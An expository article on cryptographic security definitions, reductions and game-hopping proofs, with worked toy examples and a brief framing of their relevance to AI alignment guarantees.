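# Security against every bounded adversary: cryptographic definitions, reductions and their use for AI alignment

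## What does it mean to be secure against every efficient attacker?

Cryptography is the study of how to communicate and compute safely when somebody hostile is listening or interfering. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have largely worked by defining mathematically what it means for a system to be secure, then proving that a particular system meets the definition. The proof usually assumes that some well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. A system with such a proof resists every attacker who stays within stated limits on computing time and access, including attackers who use methods nobody has invented yet.

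AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, has a similar problem. Developers can test a system for the failures they think of, but a capable system may find others. Some alignment researchers have asked whether cryptography-style guarantees could cover every strategy an AI system can compute. The answer depends a good deal on how cryptographic guarantees work, and those start with a definition.

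### Safe until the next attack

For centuries, designers judged a new cipher by trying the known codebreaking methods on it. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon traced the weakness of many systems to this habit, since they withstood every method known at the time but were broken by methods invented later.

A cipher's number of possible keys determines only how long it takes to try them all, and other attacks can be much faster. The simple substitution cipher, for example, replaces each letter of the alphabet with another and has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26. Shannon imagined an electronic device that tries one key every microsecond. It would need about 6 × 10^12 years on average to find the right one. (His own figure is half that, because he rounded 26! down.) Puzzle solvers nevertheless break this cipher with pencil and paper. Some letters are much more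 common than others in English, so a solver can check a guess about a single letter without knowing the rest of the key, and each check eliminates a huge number of keys. If every check eliminated half of the remaining keys, about 88 checks would be enough to find the right one. About 30 letters of ciphertext (the encrypted text) are normally enough to leave only one sensible solution.

An example, such as a successful attack, can show that a system is broken, but no example can show that it is secure, as Reyzin points out in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, his lecture notes for a cryptography course at Boston University. He quotes Edgar Allan Poe, an amateur cryptographer, who held that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve". Poe's claim was a fair generalization from the ciphers of his day. Going beyond generalization from examples requires a statement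 about all attacks, which in turn requires a definition of what an attack is and when it succeeds.

### Perfect secrecy and its price

Shannon gave the first such definition, and it makes the attacker's method irrelevant. Before intercepting anything, the attacker has some idea of how likely each message is. Perhaps "attack" has a probability of 70% and "retreat" 30%. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every possible ciphertext and whatever the starting probabilities, the attacker's probabilities after seeing the ciphertext are exactly what they were before. An equivalent condition is easier to check. For any two messages m1 and m2 and any ciphertext c, with the key drawn at random,

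Pr[m1 encrypts to c] = Pr[m2 encrypts to c].

Unlimited computing time is of no use against a cipher like this, because the ciphertext alone contains no information about the message.

The one-time pad, which the engineer Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919 for telegraph traffic, is such a cipher. It combines an n-bit message with a key of n random bits by exclusive-or, writing 0 in each position where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The receiver repeats the operation on the ciphertext with the same key to recover the message. For any given message and ciphertext, exactly one of the 2^n keys turns the message into the ciphertext, so every ciphertext has probability 2^−n whatever the message was.

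The drawback is that the key must be as long as the message and can be used only once. To send a gigabyte in perfect secrecy, the sender and receiver must already share a gigabyte of secret random bits. If they use the same key twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the key and obtain the exclusive-or of the two messages, which reveals a lot about both.

Every perfectly secret system needs at least as many keys as possible messages. When an attacker sees a ciphertext c, every possible message must remain a possible decryption of c, since otherwise the attacker could rule that message out. Each key decrypts c to only one message, so each message needs a different key. Shannon thought perfect systems were worth using for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or where only a few messages are possible, but impractical for large volumes of traffic. Reyzin concludes,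 as the field eventually did, that anything more efficient requires assuming a limit on the adversary's computing power.

### Limiting the attacker's computation

Shannon devoted the last part of his paper to what he called practical secrecy, meaning the number of man-hours an enemy would need to solve a cipher. He conceded that he could not define the ideas precisely enough to prove theorems about them. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to give a precise definition of secrecy against attackers with limited computation.

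In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a second key secret for decrypting. In RSA, the best-known early scheme, encryption applies a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse without the secret key. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compared this protection to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Onlookers can still recognise people they know well, and can see a stranger's height and hair colour. Similarly, a function that is hard to reverse on random inputs might be easy to reverse on English sentences, and even when nobody can recover the whole message, somebody may be able to recover part of it.

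The second worry had already come true in a protocol that other cryptographers had proposed for mental poker, a card game played over the telephone with encrypted cards. Richard Lipton had found that players could easily compute one bit of information about cards that should have stayed hidden, and one bit can reveal whether a card is red or black.

Goldwasser and Micali wanted an attacker with realistic resources to learn nothing. To state that, they had to define "realistic resources." A modern definition starts with a *security parameter*, λ, a number, often the key length in bits, that the designer can raise to make the scheme harder to break. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tested 10^18 of them every second would take about 10^13 years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. Perfect secrecy fails because the attacker would eventually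 succeed, but the attack takes too long to matter in practice.

But the substitution cipher also looked safe by that calculation. A definition has to cover every algorithm within the attacker's budget, including those that don't try every key. The usual budget is *probabilistic polynomial time*, or PPT, which means the algorithm may toss coins and its running time grows at most as some fixed power of λ, such as λ^2 or 50λ^7. Cryptographers call such algorithms "efficient". This definition is convenient because an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm is still efficient. It also reflects how the attacker's work can grow much faster than the honest users' work. Suppose encryption takes λ^3 steps and the best attack takes 2^λ. Doubling λ from 128 to 256 multiplies the honest users' work by eight and the attacker's by 2^128.

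Any attacker can also succeed by luck. A program that guesses a 128-bit key at random is right with probability 2^−128, so no definition can require a success rate of zero. Instead, the rate must be *negligible*, meaning that as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ^c for every constant c. For example, 2^−λ is negligible but 1/λ^10 is not, even though both are tiny at λ = 128. The threshold is set there because an attacker can try repeatedly. An attack that works with probability 1/λ^10 becomes reliable after roughly λ^10 independent attempts, which is still polynomial, whereas a negligible chance of success stays negligible after any polynomial number of attempts.

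Besides the attacker's resources, the definition must specify the attacker's *access*, meaning what the attacker sees and may ask for, and the *goal*, meaning what counts as a break. Cryptographers conventionally make pessimistic assumptions about access. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system's design and lacks only the key, because the enemy will eventually find out the design, and cryptographers still assume this.

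The definition deliberately leaves the adversary's strategy open. An *adversary* is any algorithm that stays within the limits on resources and access and tries to reach the goal. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on applying cryptographic ideas to machine learning, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) recommend the same approach for AI systems, which is to prepare for the worst strategy while assuming a limit on the adversary's time.

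### The indistinguishability game

Cryptographers usually write a definition of this kind as a *security game*, a scripted interaction between the adversary and a referee called the challenger, with a rule for who wins. The standard game for public-key encryption, called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), goes as follows.

1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key for security parameter λ, and gives the adversary the public key.
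2. The adversary computes whatever it likes. Since it has the public key, it can encrypt any messages it wants and study the results.
3. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, m0 and m1, and hands them over.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get a bit b, encrypts m_b, and returns the ciphertext c.
5. The adversary computes some more and outputs a guess at b. It wins if the guess is right.

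An adversary that ignores c and guesses wins half the time. Its *advantage* is how far it gets from that trivial score, and the scheme is secure if, for every PPT adversary A,

|Pr[A wins] − 1/2| is negligible in λ.

The absolute value is there because an adversary that is wrong 90% of the time is as dangerous as one that is right 90% of the time, since anyone can reverse its answers.

Letting the adversary choose the two messages makes the guarantee stronger, even though no real eavesdropper gets to do so. Real attackers often know a lot about what a message might be, and a designer cannot predict how much, so the game allows for the extreme case in which the attacker has narrowed it down to two candidates and picked the pair that is easiest to tell apart. The guarantee is also stronger because the adversary doesn't have to recover a key or read a message to win. It only has to guess which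 of the two messages was encrypted slightly more often than chance. Step 3 requires equal lengths as a practical concession, since a longer message generally produces a longer ciphertext.

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) defines an early form of this game, called "polynomial security". It splits the adversary into a message-finder, which looks for two messages whose encryptions might be distinguishable, and a line-tapper, which tries to tell those encryptions apart. The definition allows any model of computation with polynomial resources, but the paper's theorems use circuits, which can differ for each key length and are therefore slightly more powerful than a single PPT algorithm. In stronger games from later work, the adversary can also request decryptions of other ciphertexts.

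### Every deterministic public-key cipher loses

A public-key scheme cannot meet this definition if it is deterministic, meaning that the same message under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. The adversary picks two different messages, m0 and m1, and receives the ciphertext c. It then encrypts m0 itself with the public key and compares the result with c. The bit b is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so the adversary wins every time, with an advantage of 1/2, the largest possible.

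RSA in its original form fails because it is deterministic, as Goldwasser and Micali noted. Every other scheme that encrypts by applying a fixed function also fails, whatever number theory it uses. Real attackers can do the same thing outside the game. If the possible messages are "buy" and "sell", or the entries in a list of a million passwords, an eavesdropper can encrypt all the candidates and look for a match.

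So encryption has to involve randomness, which explains the word "probabilistic" in both titles. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver picks two secret primes, say 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77, together with a number that is not a square modulo either prime, such as 6. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x that shares no factor with 77 and sends x^2 modulo 77. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks x the same way and sends 6x^2 modulo 77. With x equal to 2, 3 or 5, a 0 becomes 4, 9 or 25, and a 1 becomes 24, 54 or 73. To decrypt, the receiver divides the ciphertext by 7 and looks at the remainder. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so one of those remainders means 0, and 3, 5 or 6 means 1. Someone who does not know the factors cannot run that test. 77 is easy to factor, but with primes of many hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way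 to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 without the factors, and the security of the scheme depends on that problem being hard.

The comparison attack doesn't work against this scheme. The adversary can encrypt m0 as often as it likes, but at realistic sizes it will practically never produce the ciphertext that the challenger sent. The scheme's ciphertexts are long, because each bit of the message becomes a number as long as the public modulus. Later schemes produce much shorter ones.

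### Who moves first

The phrase "for every PPT adversary" does most of the work in the definition, and a lot depends on where it stands. Compare two claims:

- There is a scheme such that every efficient adversary fails against it.
- For every efficient adversary there is a scheme against which it fails.

The bottom claim is nearly worthless, because a company can keep it true indefinitely by patching its cipher after each published attack, even if every new version falls to the next one. The top claim is the cryptographic one. It has the designer commit to a scheme before the adversary, who has seen the scheme, responds. Shannon described cipher design the same way, as a two-move game in which the designer picks a system and the cryptanalyst, after learning which one, chooses a method of attack.

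The challenger draws the keys at random after the adversary is chosen. For any particular key pair, a short, fast program with the secret key written into its code breaks it every time. "Every adversary" includes that program, even if nobody knows which program it is. The definition can still be satisfied because the keys are drawn later, and a program with one key built in is useless against nearly all other key pairs. The adversary may therefore depend on the design in any way, but not on the key or the challenger's coin tosses.

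The full condition is that for every PPT adversary A and every constant c, there is a threshold λ0 such that A's advantage is less than 1/λ^c for all λ > λ0. The threshold has to depend on the adversary, because for any fixed λ some PPT adversary wins. For λ = 128, one such adversary is a program containing a table that lists the secret key for every public key of that size. No one could build it, but the program is finite and can stop immediately on larger inputs, so it counts as PPT. It wins at λ = 128 and fails at larger values, so its threshold must be at least 128.

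Read literally, the definition therefore gives no guarantee about any particular key length. The function 2^(−√λ) is negligible, but at λ = 128 it is about 1 in 2,500, which is far too high a failure rate for a bank. For real products, cryptographers use a concrete version of the definition. They replace "polynomial" and "negligible" with numbers and require that no attack taking fewer than t steps has an advantage above ε. The logical form is the same, and the attacker may still use any strategy within that limit.

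### Nothing learned from the ciphertext

A guessing game about two messages may not seem to capture secrecy, because users want an eavesdropper to learn nothing useful about whatever message they send. Goldwasser and Micali defined this goal directly as *semantic security*, which means that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute about the message from the ciphertext, the attacker could also compute without the ciphertext.

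The definition of semantic security compares two situations. In both, a sender draws a message m at random from a known distribution, and f is some function of the message, such as the whole message, its last digit, or whether it mentions a certain name. In the comparison case, the adversary guesses f(m) without seeing any encryption of m, so its best guess is the most likely value. In the real case, the adversary chooses f, then receives an encryption of m, and then guesses f(m). The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better in the real case. The adversary can choose any f, however complicated, even one that isn't computable.

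An attacker's success should be compared with that of always guessing the most likely value, because many messages are predictable. If 95% of the messages on a line are "nothing to report", an attacker who always guesses this is right 95% of the time without using the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali used the same comparison in 1982 to introduce the term "advantage". If a yes-or-no property holds with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, an adversary has an advantage of ε when it can guess the property correctly with probability greater than p + ε.

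Semantic security is the computational counterpart of perfect secrecy, under which the ciphertext contains no information about the message. A semantically secure ciphertext may contain all the information about the message, but in a form that no efficient algorithm can extract.

Goldwasser and Micali proved in their 1984 paper that every scheme that passes the two-message test is semantically secure. An adversary that extracts information from ciphertexts must respond differently to encryptions of different messages. By sampling messages and counting its answers, one can efficiently find a pair on which its behaviour differs, and the adversary can use that pair to win the game. The converse is easier to prove. If an adversary can tell encryptions of m0 and m1 apart, and the sender picks one of the two at even odds, let f be which message was picked. Nobody can guess f correctly more than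 half the time without the ciphertext, but the adversary can with it. (For this direction, both definitions must let the choice of messages depend on the public key.) The two definitions are therefore equivalent. Cryptographers generally work with the game, because proofs about it are simpler, but think in terms of semantic security.

The agreement between the definitions is also a reason to trust them. No theorem can show that a formal definition matches an informal idea such as secrecy, so some assurance is about the most we can have. Reyzin remarks, about the two versions of perfect secrecy, that when two definitions both look right and turn out to be equivalent, that gives some assurance that the formalisation was correct.

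### Forgery, and other goals

The same approach applies to goals other than secrecy. A digital signature is a string that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message, and that anybody can check with the matching public key. The security goal is that nobody else can produce one. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gave the definition of this goal that became standard.

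The challenger generates a key pair and publishes the public key. The adversary then requests signatures on messages of its choice. It can make as many requests as its running time allows and base each one on the signatures it has already received. To win, it must produce a valid signature on a message it never asked about, which can be gibberish. Guessing has almost no chance of producing a valid signature, so the baseline is zero instead of the earlier 1/2. The scheme is secure if every PPT adversary wins with negligible probability.

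This definition also favors the attacker. It lets the forger obtain signatures on hundreds of texts of its choice, which few real forgers could do, and it counts a forged signature on nonsense as a success, which would satisfy few of them. It counts every forgery because a designer who tried to specify which messages are worth forging would be guessing about applications that do not exist yet.

| | Perfect secrecy | Indistinguishability | Unforgeable signatures |
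|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | unlimited | PPT | PPT |
| Access | the design and one ciphertext | the design, the public key, and an encryption of one of two messages it chose | the design, the public key, and signatures on messages it chose |
| Goal | learn anything about the message | tell which of the two messages it was | sign one new message |
| Success allowed | no better than without the ciphertext | 1/2 plus a negligible amount | negligible |
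| Strategy | free | free | free |

### The system also has to work

The defender can win all of these games trivially. If an encryption scheme turns every message into the empty string, the ciphertext is the same for m0 and m1, so no adversary does better than chance, however much computing power it has. The scheme is perfectly secure, but the receiver learns nothing from the ciphertext either. Likewise, if a signature scheme's verification procedure rejects every signature, nobody can forge one.

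So every security definition is paired with *completeness*, the requirement that the system works when everyone behaves honestly. For encryption, where most textbooks call it correctness, it means that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the message. For signatures, it means that genuine signatures pass the check. Reyzin includes this requirement in the definition of an encryption scheme itself, before introducing security, and Goldwasser and Micali do the same. Completeness is usually easier to verify than security, since it concerns only users who follow the instructions. It is still necessary, because without it a useless system could meet the security requirement.

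Completeness also makes security difficult. The proof that perfect secrecy needs long keys used completeness at the step where each key decrypts a ciphertext to only one message. The conflict is stronger in public-key encryption, where an adversary with unlimited computation can always win the indistinguishability game. It can encrypt m0 with every possible sequence of coin tosses and look for c among the results. Because decryption always works, no ciphertext can be an encryption of both m0 and m1, so the adversary learns for certain which message was encrypted. A public-key scheme can therefore be both complete and secure only if the definition of security limits the adversary's computation.

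No one has proved that any scheme satisfies this definition. A proof would have to show that no efficient algorithm exists for a certain task, and complexity theorists do not know how to prove statements that strong. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged this in 1984 and started from an assumption about number theory that mathematicians had tried and failed to disprove for centuries.

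## How can a proof cover attacks nobody has thought of?

Goldwasser and Micali got around this by proving that their scheme is secure if a certain problem in number theory is hard. Most security proofs since then have had the same form. They usually establish the equivalent contrapositive, that if somebody can break the system, the problem is easy. This is far easier to work with than a direct claim about every efficient algorithm that anyone will ever write. Cryptographers only need to show how to turn any adversary that breaks the system into a solver for the problem. They call this construction a *reduction*.

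### The attacker as a component

An early reduction, which Michael Rabin published in 1979, is simple enough to follow with small numbers. Rabin's encryption squares the message modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes, so breaking it means finding square roots modulo N. If an adversary can do that, we can use it to factor N. To factor N = 77, we pick a random number, say 10, square it to get 100, and give the adversary the remainder modulo 77, which is 23. The number 23 has four square roots modulo 77, namely 10, 67, 32 and 45. The adversary has seen only 23, so it can't tell which root we started with, and half the time its answer will be 32 or 45. If the answer is 32, we subtract 10 to get 22. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, which is a factor of 77. An answer of 45 gives the factor 7 in the same way. Answers of 10 and 67 don't help, but we can try again with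 a new random number.

Rabin's argument doesn't depend on how the adversary finds square roots, so it covers unknown attacks, just as a geometry proof that begins "let ABC be any triangle" covers triangles nobody has drawn. If someone breaks the scheme using mathematics that doesn't exist yet, the same few lines of arithmetic will turn that attack into a factoring program.

Plain squaring is still not secure in the indistinguishability game, because it is deterministic. The proof for a scheme that is secure in this game is a little more complicated.

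### A huge random table, squeezed into a short key

Suppose two people want to encrypt many messages with one shared secret key. LibreTexts' *CPA Secure Encryption Based On PRFs* starts with an idealised version in which they instead share a huge table of random strings. To encrypt a message, the sender picks a random row number r, combines the message with the string in that row by exclusive-or, and sends the result and r. An eavesdropper who sees r still doesn't know what the row contains. As long as no row is used twice, every message gets its own one-time pad. But with 128-bit row numbers, the table has 2^128 rows, too many for anyone to store.

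A *pseudorandom function* replaces the table with a short key. It is an efficiently computable function F that takes a key k and an input x and returns a string F_k(x). For simplicity, let keys, inputs and outputs all be n bits long, where n is the security parameter.

The definition is another security game. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, it draws a random key k and answers every query x with F_k(x). On tails, it answers with f(x), where f is a truly random function. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, pictures a truly random function as a box with a gnome inside. When the gnome receives a new input, it picks a random string, writes the input and the string in a list, and returns the string. If the same input comes up again, the gnome returns the same string.

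The adversary in this game is called a distinguisher, D. It makes as many queries as its running time allows, then outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

ε = |Pr[D outputs 1 when given F_k] − Pr[D outputs 1 when given f]|,

and F is pseudorandom if ε is negligible for every PPT distinguisher. (Measured as the chance of guessing the coin, the advantage would be half as large, which makes no difference to whether it is negligible.)

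The two cases are very different mathematically. There are only 2^n keys but 2^(n·2^n) functions from n bits to n bits, so almost none of these functions equal F_k for any key k. The definition requires only that nobody with limited time can tell the two cases apart.

One way to build such a function, from Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, is to start with a generator G that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random to any efficient algorithm. *CPA Secure Encryption and Pseudo Random Functions* (Kalai, 2025) describes the construction as a binary tree with the key k at the root. Applying G to a node's string gives 2n bits, whose left and right halves become the strings of the left and right children. F_k(x) is the string at the leaf reached by reading the bits of x as left and right turns. The tree has 2^n leaves, but reaching any one takes only n applications of G. In practice,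 designers more often use a block cipher such as AES, whose security nobody has reduced to a simpler hard problem but which has withstood decades of attack.

### The proof

The encryption of an n-bit message m is the pair

(r, F_k(r) ⊕ m),

where r is a fresh random n-bit string and ⊕ is exclusive-or. The receiver knows k, computes F_k(r) and cancels it.

Because this scheme has no public key, an adversary cannot encrypt anything on its own. The shared-key version of the indistinguishability game therefore gives it an *oracle*, a function it can query without seeing how it works. The adversary A can request encryptions of any messages it likes, before and after it submits m0 and m1. Let q be the number of encryptions it requests from the oracle.

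Ciampi, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, proves the scheme secure by building a distinguisher D out of A. D is playing the pseudorandom-function game, so it has access to some function O, and it has to find out whether O is F_k or truly random. It takes the challenger's role towards A:

1. Whenever A requests an encryption of a message m, D draws a random r, queries O on r, and returns (r, O(r) ⊕ m).
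2. When A submits m0 and m1, D tosses a coin to get b, draws a random string r*, and returns (r*, O(r*) ⊕ m_b).
3. When A outputs its guess, D outputs 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

D takes about as long as A, plus the time for q + 1 queries, so if A is efficient, D is too.

Suppose O is F_k. Then everything A receives has the same distribution as in the real game, and D outputs 1 exactly when A wins. So Pr[D outputs 1 when given F_k] = Pr[A wins].

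Now suppose that O is a truly random function f. If r* differs from the r in every other encryption, then f(r*) is a random string that plays no part in anything else A has seen. It is a one-time pad, and A guesses b correctly with probability exactly 1/2, however much computing power it has. If r* does match the r of another encryption, A may win outright. It knows the message m' in that other encryption, so it can compute f(r*) by cancelling m' from the ciphertext, and then use f(r*) to decrypt the challenge. Each of the q other strings matches r* with probability 2^−n, so the chance that any of them does is at most q/2^n. Even if A wins every time this happens,

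Pr[D outputs 1 when given f] ≤ 1/2 + q/2^n.

D's two probabilities differ by ε, by definition. Therefore

Pr[A wins] ≤ 1/2 + ε + q/2^n.

If F is pseudorandom, ε is negligible. Since A is efficient, q is at most polynomial in n, so q/2^n is negligible too, and the scheme is secure.

With n = 128 and q = 2^40 (about a trillion encryptions), q/2^n is 2^−88, or roughly 3 in 10^27. The random strings have to be long for this to work. If r had only 32 bits, 2^40 encryptions would use each value an average of 256 times, and the bound would be useless.

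The figure of 2^−88 also applies to only one challenge message. Across all 2^40 messages, the risk is that any two share an r, which would amount to using a one-time pad twice. There are about 2^79 pairs, so the chance is about 2^−49. Kalai's rule of thumb, to encrypt far fewer than 2^(n/2) messages, keeps such repeats unlikely.

Kalai argues in the opposite direction, starting from an adversary A that wins noticeably more than half the time. Rearranging the bound gives ε ≥ Pr[A wins] − 1/2 − q/2^n. An adversary that wins 60% of the time after 2^40 encryptions would therefore yield a distinguisher with an advantage of at least 0.1 − 2^−88. The calculation uses only A's running time, its number of queries and how often it wins.

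An adversary A can't defeat the proof by behaving differently inside the reduction. When D has access to F_k, A's view is the same as in the real game, so A can't behave differently. When D has access to a truly random function, A might detect the substitution and start guessing at random, but it would then succeed less often. Because D's output depends on whether A succeeds, D would then distinguish F from a random function, which the assumption rules out.

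### Chains of games

The encryption proof compares the real scheme with an imaginary one that is easier to analyse. When the two are too different to compare directly, cryptographers add intermediate games, each hard to tell from the next. They call this a *hybrid argument* because the intermediate games mix parts of the two originals. If an adversary's chance of winning barely changes at each step and there aren't too many steps, that chance barely changes between the first game and the last.

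Suppose the encryption scheme uses AES. For a fixed key, AES is a permutation, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, whereas a random function sometimes gives the same output twice. So the chain needs an extra game. With n = 128 and q = 2^40:

| Game | How the pads are made | Most that A's chance of winning can change from the game before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AES with a random key (the real scheme) | |
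| 1 | a random permutation | the advantage of some efficient distinguisher against AES |
| 2 | a random function | about 2^−49 |
| 3 | a random function, except that the challenge message always gets a fresh random pad, even if its r repeats | 2^−88 |

In Game 3, A wins exactly half the time. Adding up the changes bounds how often it can win in Game 0.

Shoup found that such chains can usually be built from three kinds of step. The first, used to go from Game 0 to Game 1, relies on a hardness assumption, and the proof has to supply a distinguisher, as D was supplied above. The second, used to go from Game 2 to Game 3, relies on a failure event, here a repeated r. The two games run identically unless the failure happens, so A's chance of winning differs between them by at most the probability of the failure. The third rewrites a game in an equivalent form, for example by replacing a random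 function with the gnome and its list, to make the next step easier to follow.

*The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs* (Bellare and Rogaway, 2006) develops a stricter version in which every game is a program. Two games are "identical until bad" if their code differs only in what happens after a flag named *bad* has been set, and an adversary's advantage in telling them apart is at most the probability that it sets the flag. Bellare and Rogaway wrote games as programs partly so that software could help to write and check the proofs. This is useful because security analyses can contain subtle flaws, as Barthe notes in *Formalization of Security* (2026).

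Bellare and Rogaway's main example was triple encryption, which applies a block cipher three times with independent keys. Banks and others had used it for years with DES, an older cipher whose 56-bit keys were too short, but whether it was stronger than single or double encryption had long been an open problem. They modelled the cipher as an independent random permutation for each key. In this idealised model, at DES's sizes, an adversary needs about 2^78 queries to reach an advantage of one half against triple encryption, compared with 2^55 for single encryption and 2^55.5 for double. The result limits only the number of queries, not how much the adversary computes between them.

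Some chains of hybrids grow with the size of the task. Suppose an adversary sees ℓ ciphertexts and tries to tell whether they encrypt the list m_1, …, m_ℓ or the list m'_1, …, m'_ℓ. In hybrid i, the first i ciphertexts come from the m' list and the rest from the m list, so hybrid 0 encrypts the m list and hybrid ℓ encrypts the m' list. If the adversary distinguishes these two hybrids with advantage δ, its advantage between neighbouring hybrids averages at least δ/ℓ. The reduction picks a random position, submits the two candidate messages for that position as its challenge, and requests encryptions of the other messages in the hybrid from the oracle. It wins the single-message game with an advantage proportional to δ/ℓ. The argument therefore works for a polynomial number of steps, although more steps weaken the guarantee, but it fails for an exponential number.

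The tree has exponentially many nodes, so the proof for the tree construction has to work within this limit. It replaces the pseudorandom strings with truly random ones level by level, starting at the root. An adversary that makes q queries reaches at most q nodes on any level, so only those nodes need replacing. The chain therefore has about nq steps instead of 2^n.

### Restarting the attacker

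A *black-box* reduction uses the adversary only through its inputs and outputs. It may run the adversary on inputs of its choice, including the adversary's random bits, and answer the adversary's queries. Some proofs use the adversary's code, but most do not need to.

A reduction may also stop the adversary, put it back in an earlier state, and continue with different answers. This is legitimate because an adversary can be written, as in Shoup's notation, as a deterministic function of its coin tosses and the answers it has received so far. Given the same coins and answers, it does the same thing again, so the reduction can change one answer and see what the adversary would have done instead.

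Restarting is useful in identification protocols, where someone proves that they know a secret number x without revealing it. In a protocol by Claus Schnorr, everyone knows y = g^x, computed in a group where finding x from y is supposed to be hard. The prover picks a random a and sends g^a. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover answers s = a + cx, which the verifier can check using y. Suppose an impostor who knows only y can pass this test. The reduction runs the impostor until it has sent g^a, saves its state, and sends the challenge c = 2. Say the answer is 77. It then restores the saved state and sends c = 1, and the answer is 47. Both answers contain the same a, so subtracting them gives x = 30. The reduction has solved the hard problem, which means that no efficient impostor can pass often enough to matter. (In the real protocol, the arithmetic is modulo the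 size of the group, and c ranges over a huge set. An impostor who passes 10% of the time passes both runs at least about 1% of the time.)

No real verifier could do this, because it can't rewind the prover. But a reduction is a mathematical construction. We only need to show that if the attacker existed, the solver would exist too, so nobody has to run the reduction on a real attacker.

The trick assumes that the adversary's state can be saved. A quantum computer's state cannot, in general, be copied, so proofs that restart the adversary need extra work before they cover quantum attackers. The encryption proof runs A only once, so it also holds against quantum attackers as long as F withstands quantum distinguishers.

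### Why the proofs begin with "if"

Removing the hardness assumption would settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. The open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. For example, a completed Sudoku is quick to check, but large Sudokus seem slow to solve.

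If P equaled NP, no pseudorandom function could exist. A distinguisher could query its function on two inputs and look for a key k such that F_k gives both answers. Checking a candidate key takes only two evaluations of F, so finding one would also be quick. When the function is F with some key, a suitable k always exists. When the function is truly random, each of the 2^n keys matches both n-bit answers with probability 2^−2n, so the chance that any key fits is at most 2^−n, and the distinguisher would almost never be wrong. An unconditional proof that some F is pseudorandom would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP. The same is true of public-key encryption, because if P equaled NP, the search through every possible sequence of coin tosses would be quick too.

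The question was still open in late November 2026, according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026). Even a proof that P does not equal NP would not be enough for cryptography. It would mean that for some problem in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare and hard to find. Encryption needs problems that are hard for nearly every randomly drawn key. The Block also quotes analysts at the brokerage firm K33, who say that even if P and NP differ, someone could find a fast algorithm that breaks the particular cryptography Bitcoin uses.

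Cryptographers therefore assume something stronger than P ≠ NP, usually at least that *one-way functions* exist. These are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse them on random inputs, except with negligible probability. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan give g^x modulo a prime as one candidate. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a generator, from the generator a pseudorandom function, and from that the encryption scheme above, with a reduction at each stage. Together, the reductions would turn an attack on the encryption into a method for reversing the original function.

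### "Either way, science wins"

Cryptographers often call this a win-win, because either the system is secure or an attack on it solves a famous problem. Silvio Micali put it as "Either way, science wins", as quoted by Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan.

Reductions allow hundreds of designs to rest on one problem, so every failed attempt to solve that problem counts in favour of all of them. Without reductions, experts would have to attack every new cipher separately, and a cipher that few people had examined would deserve little trust. A problem invented solely to support a new scheme gives weaker support, because few people will have tried to solve it and a solution may be of little interest to anyone but the scheme's users.

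Those users can lose if someone solves the problem, because an eavesdropper who recorded their messages years ago may then be able to read them. The damage depends on how practical the solution is. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, said that if P equals NP, almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice", because the algorithm might be too slow to use. His comment appears in Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

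A successful attack doesn't necessarily advance science either. A reduction guarantees that the attacker could solve the hard problem, but not that they would publish the solution, and an intelligence agency or a thief would have good reason to keep it secret. The Axios article reports that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in November 2026 that he was "virtually certain", based on multiple sources, that AI labs were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". Nobody had publicly confirmed this. If he is right, somebody has already learned something important about a hard problem, while the people whose security depends on it still assume that it is hard.

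## Why have systems with security proofs still failed?

A reduction covers every attack that fits the definition, provided the underlying problem is hard. But attackers have broken systems that came with proofs, including one international standard. Sometimes the problem assumed to be hard turns out to be easy, which the next section covers. In the cases below, attackers did not need to solve the problem, because the weakness was somewhere between the proof and the product.

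### Attackers who can ask for decryptions

The indistinguishability game for public-key encryption gives the adversary a public key and one ciphertext. In practice, the receiver decrypts any ciphertext that arrives and reacts to it, perhaps with an error message. An attacker can send its own ciphertexts and observe how the receiver reacts.

This makes a big difference to Goldwasser and Micali's one-bit scheme. With the small key used earlier (77 and 6), the number 24 is an encryption of 1. Multiplying it by 4, which is a square, gives 19 modulo 77, another encryption of 1. Suppose an adversary receives 24 as its challenge, and the receiver will decrypt anything except 24. The adversary asks for the decryption of 19 and learns that 24 also encrypts 1. It wins without factoring anything, but the security proof is still correct because it doesn't cover a game in which the adversary can request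 decryptions.

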